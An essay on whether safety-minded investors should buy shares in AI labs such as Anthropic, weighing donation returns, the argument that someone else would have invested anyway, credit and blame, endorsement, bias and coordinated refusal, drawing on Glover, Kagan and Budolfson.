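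Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If much of this reaches AI safety, another dollar will do less good, because the best projects will already have funding. Suppose that AI safety now receives $1 billion a year and gets a tenth of the new money, raising its budget to $4.7 billion. If g is inversely proportional to the budget, each further dollar will do about a fifth as much good as it does now. The $129 of grants from the early stake would then be worth about $27 of today's grants, and the 20 cents from the late stake about 4 cents.

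Much of the money may never reach AI safety. The founders' pledges are "revocable voluntary expressions of charitable intent", according to the company filing quoted in UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*. The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic owns, not a foundation. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), Boston University law professor Steven Dean says the fund doesn't have to give anything away and Anthropic could take all the money back.

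Anthropic gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of what the fund might address, possibly through direct payments to those affected. Charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share of the employees' money, according to KSL, though many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, warned that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". But many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which counts AI safety among its main causes, so it would be surprising if none of the money went to AI safety.

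An outside investor's grants will keep more of their value if they fund work that Anthropic's own people are unlikely to fund. The New Indian Express reports that the Public Benefit Fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political giving. Tallinn's published priorities, by contrast, have included liability laws, speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch. His critic thought most of these ideas put too little pressure on the labs, and would rather have funded local campaigns against new data centres. Few people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares would be likely to support either kind of grant.

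The other pledges also weaken the case for hedging. They rise and fall with the same share price as the investor's own stake, so safety groups would have the most money from other donors when she has the most to give. Suppose, in the two-world example, that fast progress multiplies everyone else's safety grants by five and the value of another dollar falls from 4 units to 0.8. The lab shares would then do 1.2 million units of good on average, and the index fund 1.35 million. A lung cancer charity that buys tobacco shares doesn't have this problem, because tobacco executives rarely pledge most of their wealth to cancer research. An AI safety donor who expects Anthropic's founders to keep their pledges has some reason to own investments that will hold their value if Anthropic fails.

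## The argument that someone else would have invested anyway

People who buy shares in AI labs while fearing what the labs may build often say that someone else would have bought the shares if they hadn't. This is a form of the replaceability argument, which defends an act on the grounds that another person would have done the same. For an investor, it runs like this:

1. The round would fill without me.
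2. So my money does not speed the lab up.
3. My owning the shares, or what I do with the profits, does some good.
4. So investing is permissible, and perhaps even right.

### An old defence

Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that his country shouldn't do this research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer or a guard at Bergen-Belsen could say the same. Most people don't take the defence seriously in those cases, but Glover thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it very hard to refute.

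Glover doubts that the common reply, "What if everybody did that?", answers this argument. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a fair description of an act has to include whatever affects its consequences. The question is then what would happen if every qualified scientist took the job whenever another was ready to take it instead, and still nothing would change. Leaving out what other people will do changes the answer, but it can also lead to disaster. A country might disarm because the world would be better if all countries did, and be destroyed because the others didn't.

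*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) discusses a related excuse, that one person's act is too small to matter. One example is buying a factory-farmed chicken. A shop doesn't order another bird each time it sells one, so a single purchase seems to harm no chickens. Kagan answers that some purchases must trigger a larger order. If the shop orders 100 more chickens after every 100 sales, each customer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing 100 chickens to suffer. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011), a blog post about the paper, calculates the effect for any order size N as 1/N × N, or one chicken per purchase on average.

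Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, shows how this reasoning can go wrong. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest in his stove. If Richard sells more than 18,000 this month, he will print 25,000 next month. For one purchase to add one T-shirt on average, the buyer would need about a 1 in 5,000 chance of making the 18,001st purchase. Given Richard's sales history, the chance is far smaller.

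A heavily oversubscribed round resembles Richard's basement. The earlier estimate that each extra dollar ordered in Anthropic's listing raised 4.6 cents is an average over all surplus orders, like Kagan's one chicken per purchase. An investor who knows that tens of billions of dollars of demand will go unmet can expect her order to add much less than the average.

Investing also differs from buying chickens. If an investor turns down shares in a full round, the next bidder takes them, whereas no other shopper buys a chicken because a vegetarian left it on the counter. Kagan's argument is about whether small acts add up, while the investor's defence, like the scientist's, is about whether someone will replace her.

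Budolfson points out an awkward consequence of judging people only by the difference they make. If factory farmers bred and wasted so many more animals that no customer's choice affected production, buying their meat would be harmless by this standard, even though the farmers were behaving worse. A lab could do something similar by pricing its shares so low that investors always bid for far more than it wanted to sell. It seems strange that whether investing in a lab is wrong could depend on how it prices its shares. But this doesn't show that an investor's money changes more than it seems to, so if investing in such a round is wrong, it must be for some other reason.

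### Testing the steps

The first premise is well supported for Anthropic's rounds in 2026 but doubtful for 2021, when most venture firms reportedly refused to invest. Tallinn couldn't remember ever worrying that a start-up outside AI would do more harm than good, and he thinks venture investors are so used to assuming that start-ups are beneficial that they don't treat AI as an exception. When an investor declines on moral grounds, the next bidder therefore usually won't share those concerns.

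Even if the first premise is true, the second doesn't follow from it. A round can be certain to fill and still grow a little because of one more bid. Glover gives an example of why small effects shouldn't be ignored. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now takes enough from anyone for the victim to notice, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that a share of a harm counts in proportion to its size. By the same reasoning, an investor who adds $5 million to a $10 billion round can't treat that addition as zero.

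The second premise also leaves out the money she displaces, which may go to rival labs, and any recruiting help she gives the lab she funds.

The third premise, that her ownership or profits do some good, depends on details that investors often leave vague. Profits help only if she gives enough of them away and the recipients use them well. Wei Dai, who declined to invest in Anthropic, doubts that recipients will. He said he didn't regret missing a roughly 350-fold return that he could have spent on good causes. He finds it hard to identify people whose work he is confident won't do more harm than good, and he has often regretted directing resources to others. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was trying to build a safe AI itself, he thought it should campaign for a halt to AI. Now that it does, he worries that it focuses too much on one kind of risk. In his view, investing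 in Anthropic to fund donations would have made sense only if the donations were clearly beneficial.

Sign uncertainty applies to grants as well as labs, since a grant may also do harm. The returns still have value, but a donor who is 70% confident that a grant does good, and fears that it otherwise does equal harm, should count it at 40% of its face value (0.7 − 0.3).

The conclusion also combines two claims, that investing is permissible and that it is the right choice. Investing may be permissible if it does no net harm, but to be the right choice by a strict consequentialist standard, it has to do more good than the alternatives. Suppose the entrepreneur could do 5 units of good by buying the lab's shares and donating the profits, and 8 by buying shares in chipmakers and donating those profits. The argument would show that investing in the lab is better than leaving her money in the bank,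 but not that she should do it. People who make the replaceability argument usually compare investing only with declining, and say little about where else the money could go.

### Credit and blame

Supporters of safety-minded investing sometimes say both that Anthropic would have found the money anyway and that its first investors made a safer lab possible. These claims conflict. If other people would have supplied the same money on the same terms, the lab would have existed anyway, and its first investors can't take credit for it or for the research they funded. If their money was necessary, they can take credit for the research, but they are also responsible for any part the lab played in speeding up AI.

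Owning a share of the company doesn't solve this problem. Kagan rejects dividing credit and blame by share, because belonging to a group that causes a result doesn't show that one member's act made any difference to it. By that reasoning, an investor doesn't deserve a tenth of the credit for the lab's safety work, or a tenth of the blame for a race, just for supplying a tenth of a round.

The table sets out positions that are consistent.

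| What the investor says about her money | Credit she can take | What she has to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Others would have supplied it all | None for the lab's existence; some for good uses of her votes or profits | Any effects of her name and of the money she displaced |
| There was a 20% chance that nobody else would have supplied it | On average, 20% of the good the money did | On average, 20% of the harm the money did |
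| The lab would not have started without it | The good the lab does, compared with a world without it | The harm the lab does, compared with the same world |
| Others would have supplied it, but she made the lab more careful | The extra care | Any speed the lab gained from her help |

The last row is the most attractive because it describes an investor who improves a lab without having funded its growth. Tallinn's best case for belonging there is his support for Luke Muehlhauser as a director of Anthropic, but Muehlhauser had left the board by 2025, so that influence was temporary. Recruiting is harder to classify, since an engineer who joins because people worried about safety own the company may make its models both safer and more powerful.

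An investor can also, without contradiction, claim credit for founding a lab and deny that the lab sped up AI development, perhaps because its staff and customers would otherwise have gone to rivals. But that denial is a claim about the whole industry, and an investor can't establish it by showing that enough other investors wanted to fill the round.

Tallinn mostly takes the position in the first row, since he thinks Anthropic would have raised a similar sum without him. He praises the company's attention to safety, but that doesn't commit him to saying he caused it.

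Critics who accept that other investors would have funded a lab can't consistently blame its early investors for the money. The essayist who debated Tallinn in 2025 largely conceded that venture capital would have funded Anthropic, so he focused instead on the approval that people read into an investment.

An early investor may bear a lot of blame even if his money was probably replaceable. Anthropic has raised about $246 billion, including its listing. If Tallinn's refusal to invest would have created a 1% chance that the company never started, his investment accounts for about $2.5 billion of this on average. The earlier calculation credited his stake with about $7.7 billion of extra grants. On those figures, his investment did harm overall only if a dollar in the lab does more than three times as much harm as a dollar of grants does good. If the chance was 10%, it would need to do only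 about a third as much. The funding attributed to him falls if much of the money would have gone to other labs instead, so the result depends partly on whether Anthropic added to the AI industry or took business from its competitors.

### Whether another careful lab helps

Tallinn was unsure about this when he invested. Before Anthropic existed, he had offered to fund safety research at OpenAI and met Dario Amodei there regularly, though he never put money into OpenAI. He told Semafor in 2023 that it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but "this is proliferation". By then he wanted governments to limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model.

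Critics begin with Anthropic's founders, several of whom led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before starting the company. The essayist argues that they went on to accelerate AI at Anthropic. He cites a leaked 2023 investor presentation in which Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. That July it offered a version of Claude that could read 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words) at once, about three times ChatGPT's limit. In October 2024 it released an early agent that could operate a computer.

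He concedes that none of these products was a major advance on the state of the art, which weakens the claim that Anthropic set the pace in those years. But a lab can also intensify a race by keeping up, because its rivals then have less room to slow down.

The essayist also sees a pattern in which each new lab was supposed to be more careful than the last but became another competitor. People who worried about AI supported DeepMind, which Google then bought. Distrust of DeepMind under Google helped lead to OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic. Three labs are too few to show that a fourth would go the same way, but the history is a reason to doubt that backing the most careful founders reduces the number of competitors.

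*Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of posts critical of the labs, disputes the idea that the more careful lab is a good bet. Samin asks what anyone gains if Anthropic, instead of OpenAI, builds a system that kills everyone, and does so a little sooner. His question assumes that both labs would fail. If the careful lab had even a slightly better chance of building a safe system, it might be worth having, depending on how much time everyone else loses because it exists.

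Anthropic's defenders answer that it should be compared with a world without it, where OpenAI and Google might have led the field alone. One defender doubts that the labs in that world would have cooperated as closely with government testers, or that AI safety would have had the prospect of so much money. The same defender is "uncertain" whether Anthropic has done good overall.

Another defender applied the comparison to Amazon's investment in 2023. They argued that without Anthropic, Amazon would have put its billions into a company that didn't care about making AI safe. In their view, Anthropic therefore works like a tax on commercial interest in AI that funds safety research. They put the rate at about 50%, but stressed that this was very rough. Nothing Anthropic has published supports so high a figure, because its prospectus doesn't say how much of its computing goes to safety.

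An opponent replied that without Anthropic, Amazon would have had no such company to fund, because the founders' work on GPT-3 made the lab competitive with OpenAI. Others mentioned Inflection and xAI as alternatives. Inflection had raised a large round even before ChatGPT, so investors had at least one other new lab to back. It is much less clear whether Inflection could have used Amazon's billions as well as Anthropic did.

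If the tax argument is right, it is a reason to be glad that Amazon's money went to Anthropic, but it counts against a safety-minded investor joining a round that would fill anyway, because her money keeps out the commercial money that the tax is supposed to fall on. The defender saw part of this problem, and wrote that the case for Anthropic would be weaker if only people worried about AI had funded it. An investor who thinks Anthropic does good by absorbing commercial capital should leave room for as much of it as possible.

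### What the next bidder doesn't replace

Dai gave three reasons for declining to invest in Anthropic's first round, none of which depends on whether the round would have filled without him. He didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans or views on safety. He didn't want to take part in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. And he didn't want a financial interest that would bias what he thought and said about the company.

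#### Approval

Another investor can replace Dai's money, but not the endorsement his investment might imply. Anthropic had invited several people known for worrying about AI to invest, and Dai suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement. If he had bought the shares, engineers who respected his judgement might have concluded that he thought the company was safe enough to work for, whereas a hedge fund's investment would not have affected their view of its safety.

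Dai considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted owners who would hold it to account. But he remembers that people like him were to invest through a separate company that pooled their money, and that its manager, who wasn't known for worrying about AI, would have held all the votes. Anthropic said this was normal for start-ups. Dai accepted that but noted that Anthropic could have passed the votes on to the investors. If he remembers the terms correctly, even in 2021 small investors had little power to do good as owners, but they could still lend Anthropic their names.

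Glover describes the same asymmetry for his scientist. If the scientist takes the job, the applicants who lost it will complain about the shortage of work and do nothing to discredit the research. If he turns it down on principle, he may have a small good influence on his colleagues, and he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover adds that the effect is much smaller for someone nobody has heard of.

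A refusal also has to be public to discourage others from joining. Dai thinks he first mentioned his in 2023, about two years after the round. He had formed his opinion of Amodei's views on safety from a private document, and thought it would be bad manners to discuss it in public. His silence still kept his name from encouraging anyone to join.

Someone told Dai that his money was too small to matter, so he could have invested and said publicly that this wasn't an endorsement. A more critical participant disagreed, saying that in their experience companies implicitly ask investors not to criticise them and shut critics out of later rounds. Tallinn's interviews don't show who is right. He criticised Anthropic publicly in 2023, but his known investments came in 2021 and 2022, so being shut out of later rounds may not have mattered to him.

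This objection is weakest for late purchases, which few people notice, and for shares bought anonymously on the stock exchange. It would be stronger if a well-known critic of AI publicly led a late round.

#### Bias

If Dai invests in a lab in place of a hedge fund, owning the shares could bias someone whose judgement of the lab's safety some people rely on. It could bias a hedge fund manager just as easily, but few people look to hedge fund managers for advice on whether a lab is safe. The same critical participant pointed out that an investor also joins a social circle whose members have reasons to win her over.

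Glover thinks people underestimate effects of this kind. His scientist might plan to take the weapons job and work as slowly as he can without being fired. Glover doubts the scientist could be that deceitful at work without becoming more deceitful in the rest of his life. Likewise, an investor who tells herself she owns the shares only for the sake of her grants may find some years later that she has become fond of the company.

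#### Taking part

Dai's wish not to take part in something harmful is the hardest of his reasons to assess. Glover discusses a similar principle, which he names after Alexander Solzhenitsyn. Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. On this principle, what I do matters in a way that what I fail to prevent doesn't.

Complicity sometimes consists in helping the wrongdoer. Budolfson argues that a customer whose purchase doesn't affect a factory farm's revenue hasn't given the farm the support that this kind of complicity requires. The same would hold for an investor whose money only replaces someone else's. But Solzhenitsyn's principle applies even to people who give no help, so the fact that someone else would have invested doesn't answer an objection based on it.

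Glover himself rejects Solzhenitsyn's principle. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots the other one. If the visitor refuses, he kills no one, but nineteen more people die. Glover admires people who couldn't bring themselves to shoot, but thinks we often confuse judging a person with judging an act. If declining to invest would cost AI safety billions of dollars in grants, he would presumably say that an investor who declined was an admirable person who had made a mistake. Someone who accepts the principle would disagree, and evidence about funding rounds couldn't settle the disagreement.

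### Judging a policy instead of an act

Tallinn grants that one criticism of his decision has force if a person should judge both her own act and the policy that she and people like her are following.

Suppose ten wealthy people who worry about AI each consider putting $10 million into a lab's first round. Each reasons that the round will fill without her, so all ten invest, for a total of $100 million. Each may have been right about her own $10 million, but because all ten reasoned this way, together they paid for most of the lab. Tallinn suggests that someone in this position should ask which way of reasoning would turn out best if everyone like her used it.

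This is narrower than asking what would happen if everybody did it. It counts only the people whose choices are correlated with hers, whether or not she influences them. If two people work through the same sum in the same way, each can infer the other's answer from their own without seeing the other's work.

Tallinn cited Dai's refusal as an example of this reasoning, but Dai replied that he hadn't used it. He doubted that people's choices are linked closely enough, because investors differ in how much risk they accept, how they like to spend and donate, which ethical ideas they believe and how far they trust other people's intentions. He suspected that the group whose choices truly match one person's might contain little more than copies of that person in other possible universes. Another participant argued that someone who declines because of this reasoning can expect the same only from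 others who accept it, and few investors do.

The amount of money tied to our entrepreneur's choice depends heavily on the strength of the link. As a rough example, suppose each of the other nine investors is 60% likely to invest if she does and 50% likely if she doesn't. The others' expected investment is then $9 million higher if she invests (9 × $10 million × 0.1), in addition to her own $10 million. That difference would be $90 million if the nine always chose as she did, and it is close to zero if Dai is right.

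Dustin Moskovitz follows a policy like Tallinn's, but that doesn't prove their decisions are strongly linked. People in the same circles may choose alike because they get the same advice and invitations, in which case one person's reasoning wouldn't reveal much about another's. Even a perfect link would matter only if the group supplied a large share of the round. In 2021 the safety-minded investors supplied most of the money, so judging their shared policy, rather than each investor's choice separately, could change the verdict. In the 2026 listing, the banks could have replaced them all.

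### Refusing together

Investors can also coordinate by talking to one another, which makes Dai's doubt irrelevant. The essayist thought that people worried about AI should have agreed in 2021 not to help another lab get started. The agreement would have worked only if it covered enough of the money, held until the founders gave up, and left the world better off than if Anthropic had gone ahead with these investors.

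The Series A was the best opportunity for safety-minded investors to refuse jointly. If Cohere's and Adept's rounds are a fair guide to what venture firms would have offered instead, a joint refusal would have left Anthropic with less computing power but enough money to pay its staff. The founders might also have won over more venture firms by making the company more commercial. The refusal could then have left much the same team under owners who cared less about the risks.

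The agreement would have been harder to sustain a year later, when FTX supplied most of the Series B. Keeping out Sam Bankman-Fried would then have mattered more than keeping out everyone else, and investors in 2021 could hardly have known that. They would also have had to keep refusing for about two years, and if the founders had stayed together that long, they could have tried again once ChatGPT had made it easier to raise money.

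Each investor would also have had a reason to invest while others refused. The more people refused, the more Anthropic would have needed the next investor, and the better the price it might have offered. Anyone who refused while others invested would have given up a chance at a very large profit for nothing. A pledge that took effect only once enough people had signed would have removed that risk, but it wouldn't have bound investors who never signed, such as Eric Schmidt or a venture firm.

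The essayist also wanted the wider safety community to withhold its support. That might have done more than withholding money, because skilled engineers would have been harder to replace than investors. The participant who criticised the early investors in the discussion with Dai believed that most of Anthropic's first talented employees joined because safety-minded people seemed to endorse it. No published survey confirms this. If it is true, a public refusal could have left Anthropic with fewer staff even if venture firms had filled the round.

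Such a refusal might have spread through what Glover calls a spiral, where some people's acts make others more likely to act the same way. For example, when people stop buying a currency, confidence in it weakens and still fewer people buy. If two well-known investors had declined publicly, a few engineers might have stayed away, and their absence might have worried the next investor. But Glover warns that people can rarely tell where a spiral will begin or how quickly it will grow. Anthropic's founders already had a strong reputation and a team from OpenAI, so a few refusals might not have started a spiral.

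A joint refusal that failed to prevent Anthropic from existing might have left it with more commercial owners. Suppose that preventing Anthropic would have done three times as much good as a more commercial version of the company would have done harm. A refusal would then have been worthwhile only if it had more than a 25% chance of success, because at 25% the expected good (3 × 0.25) equals the expected harm (1 × 0.75). People who think Anthropic has made AI safer wouldn't have wanted the refusal to succeed, whatever its chances. Some of those whose agreement it needed, such as the employees who joined for the sake of safety, evidently believed at the time that Anthropic would make AI safer.
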